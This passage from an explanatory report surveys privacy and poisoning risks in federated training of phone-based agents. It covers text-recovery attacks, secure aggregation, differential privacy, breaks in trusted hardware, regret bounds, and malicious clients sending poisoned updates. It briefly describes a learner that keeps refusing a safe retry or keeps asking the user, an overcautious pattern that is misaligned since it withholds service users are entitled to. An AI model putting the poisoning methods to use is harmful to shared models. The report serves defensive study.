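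With adapters of rank 4, the attack recovered 16-token texts almost perfectly from three of the four language models tested. On the fourth, it scored between 0.91 and 0.94 out of 1 for recovering words in order. When clients combined eight texts in an update, the server recovered 98 to 99.8% of the tokens, and with 64 texts it recovered 42 to 52%. Recovery was worse for longer texts. The attack needs only one round of training, so a user who notices a problem later may be too late to prevent the leak.

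The corrupted model is useless for its task. Sami and colleagues argue that users may not notice, because phones train in the background at night. This is plausible for their experiments, in which the model learned to classify stored texts. But an agent has to use its model to act, and a model that only passes words along could not fill a shopping basket. If every attempt failed, GRPO would produce no gradient and the update would reveal nothing to the server. A server could avoid this by sending a working model for errands and a corrupted one for training. To detect that, the phone would need to check which model it is training, using trusted hardware or a published fingerprint of the approved version, for example.

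### What the finished policy reveals

A trained policy retains some information about the environment it was trained in. If it always steps around a particular square, for example, that suggests an obstacle there. *How You Act Tells a Lot* (2019) used this kind of evidence to reconstruct the map of a small grid world from a trained policy. An attacker with a list of possible training environments could also identify which one the policy came from. Both experiments used simple simulated worlds, and the attacker had to know in advance either limits on how the world could work or a list of candidate environments.

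*Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an attack with a narrower aim, which is to determine whether a policy learned from trajectories the attacker already has. The attacker can observe the policy's actions but not its internals, and tests the trajectories either individually or as a group. Testing a group can give a clearer answer if each trajectory provides only weak evidence. For a shopping agent, a successful attack could confirm that a particular household's orders were in the training data, but the attacker would already need records of those orders.

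A policy trained on data from thousands of households reveals less about each of them than a policy trained on one. Unusual behaviour is the most likely to remain visible, because few other users have similar data that would obscure it. The shared policy also reaches more people than the updates do, because it goes to every participating phone, while the updates go only to the server. Differential privacy addresses this leak by limiting how much any one user can affect the policy. Secure aggregation does not, because it hides the individual updates but leaves the resulting policy unchanged.

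## Hiding each user's contribution from the server

To improve the shared policy, the server needs only the average of many phones' updates. Operators can use three protections to keep the individual updates hidden or to limit what they reveal. Each works against a different observer:

| Protection | What it hides | From whom | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure aggregation | Each phone's update | A server that follows the protocol | The total of the updates, and the finished policy |
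| Differential privacy | One user's effect on the result, up to a set limit | Anyone who sees the result | Patterns that many users share, and the updates themselves if the server adds the noise |
| Trusted execution environment | Data during processing | The operator and its staff | Whatever the approved program releases, and everything if the hardware fails |

### How masks cancel in a sum

*Secure aggregation* lets the server add up updates that it cannot read. *LightSecAgg* (So, He and colleagues, 2021) explains the standard protocol with three users. Suppose each phone's update is a single whole number. Each pair of phones first agrees on a random number, called a *mask*, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. Here the mask is 40 for phones 1 and 2, -15 for phones 1 and 3, and 22 for phones 2 and 3.

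| Phone | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +40 - 15 | 29 |
| 2 | 7 | -40 + 22 | -11 |
| 3 | 1 | +15 - 22 | -6 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The messages look random, but they add up to the correct total because each mask is added once and subtracted once. A real update has millions of entries, so each pair of phones agrees on a short secret *seed* and expands it into a long list of masks. The phones also do the arithmetic modulo a large number, like hours on a clock, so that the size of the numbers in a message reveals nothing about the update.

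Phones often lose their connection. If phone 1 disconnects before sending its message, the other two messages add up to -17 instead of 8, because the masks they share with phone 1 no longer cancel. To prepare for this, each phone splits the key that generates its masks into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it. Phones 2 and 3 give the server their shares of phone 1's key. The server regenerates the masks 40 and -15, adds their sum, 25, to -17 and gets 8.

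But phone 1 may only have been slow. If its message of 29 then arrives, the server can subtract 25 and read the update. Each phone therefore adds a second, private mask and splits the seed for that mask into shares too. The other phones help the server remove either the private mask of a phone that reported or the paired masks of a phone that dropped out, but never both for the same phone, so the private mask still hides a late update from phone 1.

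Rebuilding masks is slow when many phones take part. In a version designed by So and colleagues, the server rebuilds only one combined mask, however many phones drop out. This version ran 8.5 to 12.7 times faster than the original protocol in tests with up to 200 users.

These protections assume that the server follows the protocol and does not collude with too many phones. A dishonest operator can get around the cryptography by choosing who takes part. Kale (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems*, a draft posted to the internet's main standards body, describes an operator that fills a round with devices it controls, plus one target. The operator knows its own devices' updates, so it can subtract them from the total to get the target's. In FedAgent's two-client rounds, it would need to control only one client. To prevent this attack,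 the draft suggests selecting participants using a random seed that the operator commits to in advance.

The total can also reveal individuals' private data. Google once used secure aggregation to collect words missing from its keyboard's dictionary. Sun and Sun (2024) explain in *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* that the server could not tell who had typed a word, but it could read every word on the combined list, including words only one person had typed, such as a username or a card number. Li and Li's attack, which recovered text from an update combining 128 reviews, exploits the same weakness. Secure aggregation also stops the operator from inspecting individual updates for sabotage.

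### Limiting what one user can change

*Differential privacy* limits how much the result of training can depend on any one person. Let D be the data of all users and D′ the same data without one user's contribution. A training procedure M, which includes some randomness, is differentially private if for every set of possible results S,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

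and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceeding it. If ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, no result is more than three times as likely with a household's data as without it, apart from δ. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the household had taken part could raise that estimate to about 3% at most after studying the policy. If ε is 10, the factor is 22,000, and the estimate could rise from 1% to more than 99%.

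To meet such a limit, the system first *clips* each update. The length of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and clipping shrinks any update longer than a limit C down to that length. The system then adds random noise to the sum before dividing by the number of clients, K:

$$\bar g=\frac{1}{K}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_k\rVert}\Big)+\text{noise}\Big]$$

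If C is 1, clipping scales an update of length 4 down to length 1 and leaves one of length 0.5 unchanged. Adding or removing one household then changes the sum by at most 1, and the noise is large enough to obscure a change of that size. But the households whose experience differs most from the current policy tend to send the longest updates, so clipping tends to reduce their influence the most.

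The system has to clip each user's whole update, after all local training, rather than each trajectory. Suppose it protected single trajectories with an ε of 0.1, and a household contributed 50 grocery orders that all included infant formula. The system would protect each order well, but it would do little to hide that there is a baby in the house, because removing all 50 orders could change the probability of a result by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. This gap is serious for agents because a user's trajectories repeat the same addresses, accounts and habits. Google's keyboard team chose user-level protection for the same reason, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*.

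### How many phones the noise requires

Suppose the clipping limit is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on each coordinate, and the phones train an adapter with 10 million parameters. The noise in the sum has a length of about √10,000,000, or 3,160. Averaging divides this length by the number of clients, while the average of the clipped updates has a length of at most 1.

| Clients per round | Length of the noise in the average |
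|---|---|
| 2 | 1,580 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 6,500 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 |

Training can still work when the noise is longer than the signal, because the noise points in a new direction every round while a consistent signal builds up. After T rounds, the signal may have grown T-fold but the noise only √T-fold. With 1,000 clients per round, 100 rounds could produce a signal of up to 100 and noise of 32. With two clients per round, the signal would need at least 2.5 million rounds to match the noise, and FedAgent's main experiments ran for only 70. FedAgent's clients also return the whole policy, which has at least 1.5 billion parameters, so the noise would be longer by a further factor of at least 12. Training with two clients per round therefore cannot provide this guarantee and still teach the agent anything.

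More rounds also use up privacy, because each one gives an observer another noisy look at the same user. Researchers often keep count with a second measure, ρ (the "zero-concentrated" form of differential privacy), which simply adds up over rounds. With a noise level of σ times the clipping limit, each round a user joins costs 1/(2σ²), and the total converts to

$$\varepsilon=\rho+2\sqrt{\rho\,\ln(1/\delta)}$$

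With σ at 1 and δ at one in ten billion, a user who joins one round gets an ε of 7.3, and one who joins ten gets 26. An operator can lower ε by choosing participants at random and keeping the choice secret. In Kale's example, each round draws 25 of 250 organisations. Over 100 rounds, with δ at one in a million, noise of 1.1 times the clipping limit gives an ε of about 7.5, and noise of 2 times the limit gives about 2.9. The second guarantee is respectable, but with only 25 participants and a 10-million-parameter adapter, the noise in each average would be about 250 times as long as the largest possible signal.

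If the server adds the noise, users have to trust it with the exact sum. If every phone adds the full amount to its own update, users don't have to trust the server, but with 1,000 phones the total noise is 32 times as large, and its length in the average rises from 3.2 to 100. As a compromise, each phone can add a small share of the noise. That share alone can't protect the phone's update, so secure aggregation hides the individual updates. Adapters need extra care because a phone multiplies their two matrices together, which can amplify noise in both. Fixing one matrix and training only the other avoids both this problem and the averaging error described earlier.

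### Processing data in sealed hardware

A *trusted execution environment* is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that keeps a program's memory encrypted, which is meant to prevent even the machine's administrators from reading it. The chip can also produce an *attestation*, a signed statement of which program is running.

Google first used this hardware with its keyboard to find new words. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes the process. The phone stores words missing from its dictionary. It then gets an encryption key from a key service that runs in a trusted execution environment, and checks the service's attestation. The phone encrypts the words and uploads them with an *access policy*, a list of programs that may process them. The key service gives the decryption key only to a protected program on that list. The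 program limits how many words each phone can contribute, adds noise to the counts and releases only the common words.

An attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. Google therefore publishes the access policies and the programs in a public log that nobody can alter undetected, and phones upload data only if the log contains the relevant entries. Google can't show auditors one program and run another on people's data without leaving a trace, but somebody still has to read the code to check that it is safe. The key service also records how often programs have used each upload, because an operator that could repeat an analysis many times could average out the noise.

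The system found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. Its ε is ln 3 per device per week, compared with 10 per device per day under the earlier method if the server examined individual reports. In the worst case the weekly values add up, so a phone that contributed every week for a year would have an ε of 57.

Google has since extended the design twice. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) put a language model inside the protected hardware to sort private text, such as transcripts, into categories. Another program then releases noisy totals. At the time, the system protected each upload rather than each user, so it gave someone who uploaded often the same weak protection as the household with 50 orders.

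The second extension moved training itself to the server. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates. The access policy contains the whole training program, which can include a cap on the total privacy loss. After a crash, training may resume only from a point after the last published version of the model. Otherwise the operator could rerun a published round with fresh noise and compare the two results.

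This reverses the original idea of federated learning, in which raw data stayed on the phone. Under Google's current definition, users control which programs may use their data and how those programs must anonymise it.

### What Google's keyboard has achieved

Google's keyboard has the longest public record of these protections in use. In February 2022 Google deployed its first keyboard model with a formal differential privacy guarantee, which predicted the next word in Spanish. In June 2023 it launched a US English model that combined differential privacy with secure aggregation. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025 all the keyboard's production language models trained on user data had differential privacy. It describes the training system as relying on a trusted server, so the privacy guarantee covered what the finished models revealed but not what Google's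 server could see.

| Reported | Use | Privacy limit |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Finding new words, with noise added on each phone | ε = 10 per word if the server examines individual reports, 0.315 for anyone who sees only the combined result |
| March 2025 | Finding new words in protected hardware | ε = 1.1 per device per week |
| September 2026 | English typing model, earlier system | ρ = 0.641 |
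| September 2026 | English typing model, trained in protected hardware | ρ = 0.215 |

The two figures for 2024 describe the same system, which shows how little an ε means until the operator says who the observer is.

Daly and colleagues compared the two typing models in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. People typed about as fast with either model and corrected its suggestions about as often. The new model took three weeks to train instead of two months. Google describes the new model's privacy budget as three times smaller, which is true when the budget is measured by ρ. Measured by ε, with δ at one in ten billion, the budget falls from about 8.3 to 4.7, a reduction of less than half.

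The gain comes from better scheduling. In the earlier system, the server had to use whichever phones were charging and on wifi at the time. During 38 days of training a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received a task and 6.5 million received tasks but never finished one. Phones that were available more often, or at unpopular times, were more likely to be selected, so the model learned more from their owners. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

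Once the server has all the data, it can also spread each user's contributions evenly. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the new system used each phone's data at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. In the earlier system, a phone could take part up to eight times, as little as 561 rounds apart. For the same privacy limit, the new system needed a noise level of 5.16 instead of 9.54. Both systems used 6,500 phones per round, far fewer than the 100,000 in the simple calculation above. Google's algorithm needs fewer phones partly because some of the noise it adds in one round cancels in later rounds.

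These keyboard systems predict text or count words. None of the deployments described here trains an agent by reinforcement learning. The closest is Google's service for running models, described in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). It answers users' requests with Gemini inside protected hardware and discards their data when the session ends.

The new training system accepts any Python program, so it could in principle run reinforcement learning, but it has trained models of only up to 10 million parameters. An agent's adapter might be that small, but training it means running the multi-billion-parameter model it adapts. Daly and colleagues expect much larger models to need graphics processors inside the protected environment. The system also collects all its data before training begins, whereas an agent needs fresh attempts after each change to its policy. If collection took six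 days and training three weeks, as in Google's two examples, much of the training would use attempts by a policy that was weeks out of date. The operator could alternate between short periods of collection and training, but each new batch from the same users would use more of their privacy budget.

### Should the data leave the phone?

Google's researchers argue that protected central processing should replace much of the training on phones. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) points out that this could extend federated methods to large language models, which phones struggle to train. Protected processing also lets outsiders verify what the server does, whereas in the earlier keyboard system a determined user could inspect only the software on the phone. The argument is even stronger for agents, since training on eight ten-step errands would use about 11% of a phone's battery.

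The objection is that users now have to trust the chip maker. Meta's *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) openly accepts this for its own system, and Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the operator do not work together. Google uses AMD's technology alongside Intel's. In *AMD SEV-SNP*, a guide to the AMD technology, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) write that it replaces trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one".

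Researchers broke that technology several times in 2026. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) showed how software alone can extract the secret behind attestations on the first generation of these AMD chips. In September, XCA's *Mior* (2026) described another software attack that lets a malicious host read and change protected memory or forge attestations. A third attack, *SKYFALL*, leaks protected data through traces left in the processor's cache. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered the last two in November. Forged attestations are especially damaging to Google's design because both the phone and the key service rely on attestations to decide what to trust.

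Attackers can also target the connection between the device and the server. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a device can verify a genuine protected server and still encrypt its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

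Other attacks need physical access to the machine. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a $159 device that attaches to a server's memory and makes it discard selected writes, so the processor keeps using old data. They used it to forge attestations on Intel's hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that guarded data centres resist such attacks better, since someone has to install the device. Guards offer less protection against the operator, who owns the data centre. Asad and colleagues explain that the security model distrusts whoever manages the software but trusts whoever holds the chips not to tamper with them, although both are usually the same cloud company. De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention rogue technicians and governments that compel access as possible attackers.

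This doesn't mean anyone has read keyboard data this way. The attacks require control of Google's servers or a visit to its machines, and the keyboard's earlier system also relied on Google to follow the protocol. But if secure aggregation fails, the operator gets updates that it still has to turn back into private data, whereas a hardware failure exposes the data itself, which for an agent would mean the user's requests, screens and purchases. Google's key service deletes decryption keys after a set time, which limits how much old data a later attack could expose, though Cheu and colleagues say that outsiders can't verify this deletion.

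In May 2026 Google announced a system that combines the two approaches. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a form of secure aggregation in which each phone sends its data in a single encrypted message. The server can add up the messages without decrypting them, and small groups of phones hold the information needed to decrypt only the total, with noise added. The summing also runs inside protected hardware, which lets outsiders check the program. If the hardware fails, the individual contributions are still encrypted.

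Google is using this to measure how well Android's safety features work, which requires only sums. Federated averaging is also a sum, so the same design could in principle protect an agent's updates, although Gascón and Raykova do not report training a model with it. The phones would still have to compute those updates themselves, using the time and battery that central training was meant to save.

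## What privacy costs a learner that has to explore

Google's keyboard model predicts text, so its differential privacy guarantee only has to cover the finished model, not the suggestions on each phone. A learner that explores also chooses actions for people while it is learning. A good action depends on private facts about the person, so the learner can't choose good actions for anyone if the guarantee covers every action.

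### When the right action gives the user away

Suppose half of all households drink oat milk and half drink cow's milk, and a grocery assistant can tell which from past orders. It should put the right milk in the basket nearly every time, but then anyone who sees the basket knows which milk the household drinks. Ordinary differential privacy rules out such accurate choices. With ε at ln 2, changing one household's data may at most double the probability of any action. An assistant that offers oat milk to two-thirds of the oat-milk households must therefore offer it to at least a third of the others. No other probabilities give fewer errors on average, so a third of households get the wrong milk however long the assistant learns.

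Researchers measure this loss as *regret*, the total reward a learner loses while learning, compared with the best policy. A successful learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of users, so its average loss per user approaches zero. *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits* (Shariff and Sheffet, 2018) proves that no learner can achieve this under ordinary differential privacy when the best action depends on the user. Its example has two situations and two actions, and the wrong action earns 2 less reward than the right one. For ε below ln 2 and δ below 0.25, the regret after n users is at least n/4.

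In the milk example with δ at zero, the share of wrong baskets is at least 1/(e^ε + 1), which is 27% when ε is 1 but only one in 22,000 when ε is 10. Regret grows in proportion to the number of users in both cases, but the loss is serious only at the small values of ε that give real protection.

### Two narrower guarantees

*Joint differential privacy* leaves a user's own actions out of the guarantee. Let U and U′ be two sequences of users that differ only in user k, and let M₋ₖ be the actions the learner chooses for everyone except k. For every set E of possible actions,

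$$\Pr[M_{-k}(U)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M_{-k}(U')\in E]$$

*Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (2020) introduced this definition to reinforcement learning. Under it, all the other users could compare what their assistants did and still learn little about user k, as long as k's own actions stay private.

*Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Chowdhury and Zhou, 2021) achieves joint differential privacy with the billboard model. The learner computes a policy with ordinary differential privacy and publishes it, and each user's action depends only on that policy and the user's own data. An operator therefore also gets joint differential privacy if it adds enough noise to the combined model updates and lets each phone apply the resulting policy to its own screen.

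However, the definition lets the learner see raw trajectories. Garcelon, Pike-Burke and colleagues (2020), in *Local Differential Privacy for Regret Minimization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an app's owner could use those trajectories to train other models with no protection at all. They propose *local differential privacy* instead. The server sends the policy to the phone, which runs it on the user's true situation and returns only a randomised summary of the trajectory. For any two trajectories X and X′ and any set E of possible summaries,

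$$\Pr[M(X)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X')\in E]$$

Shariff and Sheffet's result doesn't apply here because the privacy guarantee covers the summary the assistant sends to the server, not the action it takes. The assistant can put oat milk in the basket every time, as long as the summary is vague enough.

### Counting visits with noise

Chowdhury and Zhou's algorithm works in environments with a limited number of states, such as the screens of one simple app. For each state and action, the learner counts how often users took that action in that state, adds up the rewards that followed, and counts how often each possible next state came up. A separate component adds random noise to all three, and the learner uses only the noisy versions to estimate average rewards and the chances of reaching each next state.

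To explore, the learner adds a *bonus* to the estimated value of each action. The bonus is large for actions with few visits, so the learner tries them until it has better evidence. Noise makes the counts less reliable, so Chowdhury and Zhou widen the bonus. For the reward estimate it is

$$\beta(s,a)=\frac{L}{\sqrt{\tilde N(s,a)+E}}+\frac{3E}{\tilde N(s,a)+E}$$

Here Ñ is the noisy count, E is a bound that the noise almost never exceeds, and L grows slowly with the size of the problem. The term with L accounts for uncertainty from limited data, and the term with 3E accounts for the noise. If L is 5 and E is 10, the two terms are 0.05 and 0.003 when Ñ + E is 10,000, so the noise hardly matters. When Ñ + E is 30, they are 0.9 and 1.0, and since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner has almost no information about the action.

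The amount of noise in the final count depends on who adds it. Suppose 10,000 users each run one errand, 200 of them reach a payment page that fails, and ε is 1. A trusted server can add a single random number with a standard deviation of 1.4 to the total, which gives about 200 ± 1.4. Under local differential privacy, every phone adds noise of that size to its own 0 or 1, including the 9,800 phones that never saw the page. The standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of phones, so the result is about 200 ± 141. Even if nobody had reached the page, the noisy count would be above 200 about one time in 13.

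A learner needs new counts as it goes along, which reduces the trusted server's advantage because an observer could average out noise that was drawn afresh for each count. The server usually adds noise once to the sum for each block of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more users, then builds every running total from those blocks. The total for 10,000 users combines blocks of 8,192, 1,024, 512, 256 and 16. Each user can fall into blocks of 14 different sizes, so each block needs 14 times as much noise, and the result is about 200 ± 44. If the server updates only after every 1,000 users, four block sizes are enough and the error falls to about 8. The local error remains 141 because each phone adds its noise only once.

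These figures are for a single count. A ten-step errand affects ten visit counts, ten reward totals and ten next-state counts, and Chowdhury and Zhou divide ε among all 30. That makes every error 30 times as large, or about 42 for a single central release and 4,200 for noise added on each phone.

### How regret grows with the number of users

Qiao and Wang (2022), in *Near-Optimal Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning*, tightened these results for environments with a list of states. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps in an errand and K the number of users, with one errand each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bounds on regret are

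$$\text{joint: }\sqrt{SAH^3K}+\frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon}\qquad\text{local: }\sqrt{SAH^3K}+\frac{S^2AH^3\sqrt{K}}{\varepsilon}$$

The square-root term in both bounds is the regret of learning without privacy, and no algorithm can improve on it by more than constant and logarithmic factors. Joint privacy adds regret that hardly grows with K, so the addition becomes negligible with enough users. The regret added by local privacy grows as fast as the non-private regret, so it does not become negligible however many users there are.

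The privacy term can exceed the learning term in the joint bound until the number of users is very large. RiverSwim, a standard test, has six positions in a row, two actions and a large reward at the far end. With 20 steps and ε at 1, the privacy term is the larger of the two until there are about 3.5 million users. In Qiao and Wang's simulation of RiverSwim, joint privacy added only a small, roughly constant amount of regret over 50,000 users, while local privacy still added a large amount.

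Chowdhury and Zhou found the same pattern over 20,000 users, but they tuned the width of the bonus. Their formula puts E at about 24,000 at 95% confidence, more than the number of users. In a different simulation with 25 actions described by five features, Shariff and Sheffet's private learners needed about 20 million rounds before their regret levelled off. The non-private learner's regret was too small to see on the same chart.

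In November 2026, Richard (2026), in *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy*, narrowed the range for the local model. For ε up to 1, and an environment whose rules are the same at every step, the lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee lies between

$$\frac{HS\sqrt{AK}}{\varepsilon}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H^2S^2\sqrt{AK}}{\varepsilon}$$

again leaving out constants and logarithms. The upper figure is lower than Garcelon and colleagues' by a factor of H√A, or 20 for an errand with ten steps and four actions. Part of the gain comes from asking each phone for less. The server sends a policy with one fixed action for each state, so the phone doesn't have to report its action. The phone also reports only one randomly chosen step, so it doesn't have to spread ε over the whole errand.

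Richard's lower bound is higher than the earlier one by a factor of √S. Hiding the user's state makes learning harder because the server receives a noisy reward without knowing which state it came from. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of HS, or 1,000 for ten steps and 100 states. When privacy is weak, with ε above H√A, Garcelon and colleagues' method is still better.

### Why the bounds do not cover language-model agents

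For an app with 1,000 distinct screens, ten actions and errands of ten steps, the privacy term in the joint bound is 10 billion at ε = 1. An agent can lose at most 10 units of reward per errand, so the bound guarantees nothing until there are a billion users. Without privacy, the threshold is 100,000 users. A language-model agent also reads the full text of each screen, which rarely repeats exactly, so most of its counts would be 0 or 1.

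*Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhou, 2022) describes each state by a set of features instead of listing every state, which removes the number of states from the bound. Its example is Google's keyboard, where the state is the text typed so far and the reward depends on whether the user accepts a suggestion. But the method requires the probability of each next state to be a weighted sum of features known in advance, and nobody has such features for a shopping app.

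In May 2026, He and Zhou (2026), in *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, extended joint privacy to any finite set F of candidate functions for predicting future reward. Their bound, without constants and logarithms of K, is

$$H\sqrt{CK\log|F|}+H\,(CK)^{3/5}\Big(\frac{\log|F|}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{2/5}$$

where |F| is the number of candidates. C is small if one fixed mixture of experience covers the situations that all the candidate policies would reach. The privacy term now grows faster than the learning term. If an operator goes from 10,000 users to a million, the learning cost per user falls tenfold, but the privacy cost falls only about sixfold.

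He and Zhou's algorithm scores every candidate by how well it fits the data and how much reward it predicts. It picks one at random, strongly favouring high scores, and keeps it for a whole batch of users to limit how often it reuses old trajectories. The algorithm can't score every possible setting of an adapter with 10 million parameters because there are far too many.

The theorem also needs strong assumptions. Its main version requires that applying a standard one-step update to any member of F produces another member of F. Another version drops this requirement but assumes each action leads to exactly one next state. That suits a model writing text, where adding a word has a single known result, but a tap in a shopping app may lead to a sold-out notice or a changed price. He and Zhou tested their method only in a deliberately minimal simulation.

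*Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (Attias, Levy and colleagues, 2026) studies a method closer to the way developers train language models, because it gradually shifts the policy towards actions that it predicts will do well. The method uses each batch of users only once to fit its predictions, which avoids the privacy loss from repeated releases. Privacy multiplies the regret bound by 1 + 1/√ε, which is 2 when ε is 1 and 11 when ε is 0.01. The proof covers only problems with one decision per user, such as choosing which news article to show.

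An operator could add noise to the updates of an agent trained with GRPO and obtain joint privacy, but none of these theorems would bound the agent's regret. Most of the theorems also assume that every errand comes from a different user. Zhou suggests protecting a returning user's errands as a group, which requires more noise.

The theory has needed corrections. Chowdhury and Zhou found a gap in the regret proof of the 2020 paper that introduced joint privacy to reinforcement learning, and He and Zhou found errors in two later papers on linear models.

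### Why noise hides rare dangers

Noise is the same size for common and rare situations, so it obscures rare ones much more. The table shows how many users a single count needs for the noise's standard deviation to be 10% of the count when ε = 1.

| Share of users who meet the situation | Noise added once by a trusted server | Noise added by each phone |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71 | 5,000 |
| 2% | 710 | 500,000 |
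| 0.1% | 14,000 | 200 million |

When a situation becomes ten times rarer, a trusted server needs ten times as many users, but the local privacy model needs a hundred times as many. A payment page that fails once in a thousand orders falls in the bottom row. Because counts are sums, secure aggregation could remove much of the difference, with each phone adding a small share of the noise.

Rare situations are often the ones where an agent needs to be most careful. When a payment page fails, pressing "pay" again may charge the user twice. A learner with an exploration bonus treats an uncertain action as potentially good, and privacy noise keeps the action uncertain for longer, so more users are charged twice before the learner stops. Shariff and Sheffet proved that any private learner choosing among k options has a regret of at least the order of k log(n)/ε after n rounds, because it has to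 try inferior options often enough to see the difference through the noise. *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) gives a similar minimum of d/ε for problems described by d features. In Attias and colleagues' experiments, extra exploration could improve results under stricter privacy, whereas a cautious operator would want less exploration.

A conservative learner, which avoids actions it is unsure about, may stay cautious for too long because the noise added for privacy also hides evidence that an action is safe. For example, the agent may keep refusing to retry a payment, or keep asking the user what to do, long after enough people have retried without trouble.

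A low regret bound does not rule out either failure. The bounds for listed states assume that each step's reward is between 0 and 1, so a double payment may count no more than buying the wrong brand of milk. If it affects one user in a thousand, it barely changes total regret. Qiao and Wang also describe a related analysis of learning from stored data, which assumes that every state and action has enough visits to make the noise negligible. That assumption fails in rare situations.

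Noisy counts are a greater problem for dangers that nobody thought to test for, since reports from ordinary use may be the only evidence of them. When an operator already knows about a danger, such as paying twice after a failed payment, its staff can test for it on their own accounts and write a rule against it.

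## Malicious devices that send poisoned updates

Anyone who controls a phone can make it send the server any update they like, so the server needs protection from clients, just as clients need privacy protections against the server. If the server takes a plain average of the updates, a single phone can send one extreme enough to outweigh all the others.

Suppose 100 clients each send an update to a single parameter. Ninety-nine send +1 and one malicious client sends -200. The mean is (99 - 200)/100, or -1.01, so the server moves the parameter the wrong way. Researchers call this direct manipulation of the update *model poisoning*. In *data poisoning*, the attacker instead corrupts the client's trajectories, and the client calculates its update from them as usual.

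### Combining rules that limit outliers

*Robust aggregation* replaces the mean with a rule that limits the influence of a minority of clients.

| Rule | What the server does | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Averages all the updates | -1.01 |
| Clipped mean | Shortens every update to length 1 at most, then averages | +0.98 |
| Trimmed mean | For each parameter, drops the c largest and c smallest values, then averages the rest | +1 |
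| Median | Takes the middle value for each parameter | +1 |

Clipping limits the size of an update but not its direction. If 30 of the 100 clients send -1 and the 70 honest clients send +1, clipping leaves every update unchanged and the mean falls to 0.4. The median is still +1, but only because the honest clients agree.

The median also discards what only a few clients have learned. Suppose two phones in 100 have encountered a failed payment page and the other 98 send 0 for the parameters involved. The median is 0, so the shared policy learns nothing from those two phones. A trimmed mean with c = 2 gives the same result. Both rules compare only the values that clients send, and those values aren't enough to distinguish a rare but honest update from an attack.

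### A filter built for reinforcement learning

Fan and colleagues designed FedPG-BR in 2021 to protect federated policy gradients from *Byzantine* clients, which may send anything, either by fault or on purpose. It compares whole updates instead of separate parameters. It relies on a bound σ on how far the gradient from any one attempt can be from the true gradient, so two honest updates can differ by at most 2σ.

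The server first finds every update that has more than half of all the updates within 2σ of it. From these it picks the one closest to their mean, discards every update more than 2σ away from that one, and averages the rest.

For example, suppose seven honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and three malicious ones each send -2.5. If σ, which reflects how much honest updates can vary, is 0.4, the server centres its filter on 1, discards the three malicious updates and gets an average of 1.04. If σ is 2, updates may differ by up to 4, so all ten pass and the average falls to -0.02, which cancels all learning.

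FedPG-BR narrows the filter by having each client average B attempts before it reports. The server first tries a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, and uses the wider 2σ radius only if too few clients pass. The server also makes some attempts itself to refine the policy in small steps. For a grocery assistant, this would require the operator to run errands on its own accounts.

Fan and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds if fewer than half of the clients are malicious. With K clients, a malicious share α and T rounds, the squared length of the gradient at the end is on average at most

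$$\frac{2\Psi\Delta}{T\sqrt[3]{B}}+\frac{8\sigma^2}{B(1-\alpha)^2}\Big(\frac{1}{K}+12V\alpha^2\Big)$$

Here Δ is the policy's shortfall at the start, Ψ depends on how smoothly rewards change with the parameters, and V grows slowly with K. More rounds shrink the first term, and more clients shrink the 1/K inside the brackets. The other term in the brackets, 12Vα², comes from the malicious clients, and only more attempts per client reduce its effect. A small gradient means small changes would no longer improve the policy much, but the policy may not be the best one.

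In the main tests of FedPG-BR, which uses a robust rule to combine updates, three of ten clients were malicious. They sent random numbers, took random actions, or reversed their true update and multiplied it by 2.5. On Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, each attack made plain averaging do worse than a client training alone, and random actions stopped plain averaging from learning at all. FedPG-BR did about as well as it did with ten honest clients. Since a broken device can also act at random, an operator has reason to use a robust rule even if it expects no attackers.

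### Why honest updates look like attacks

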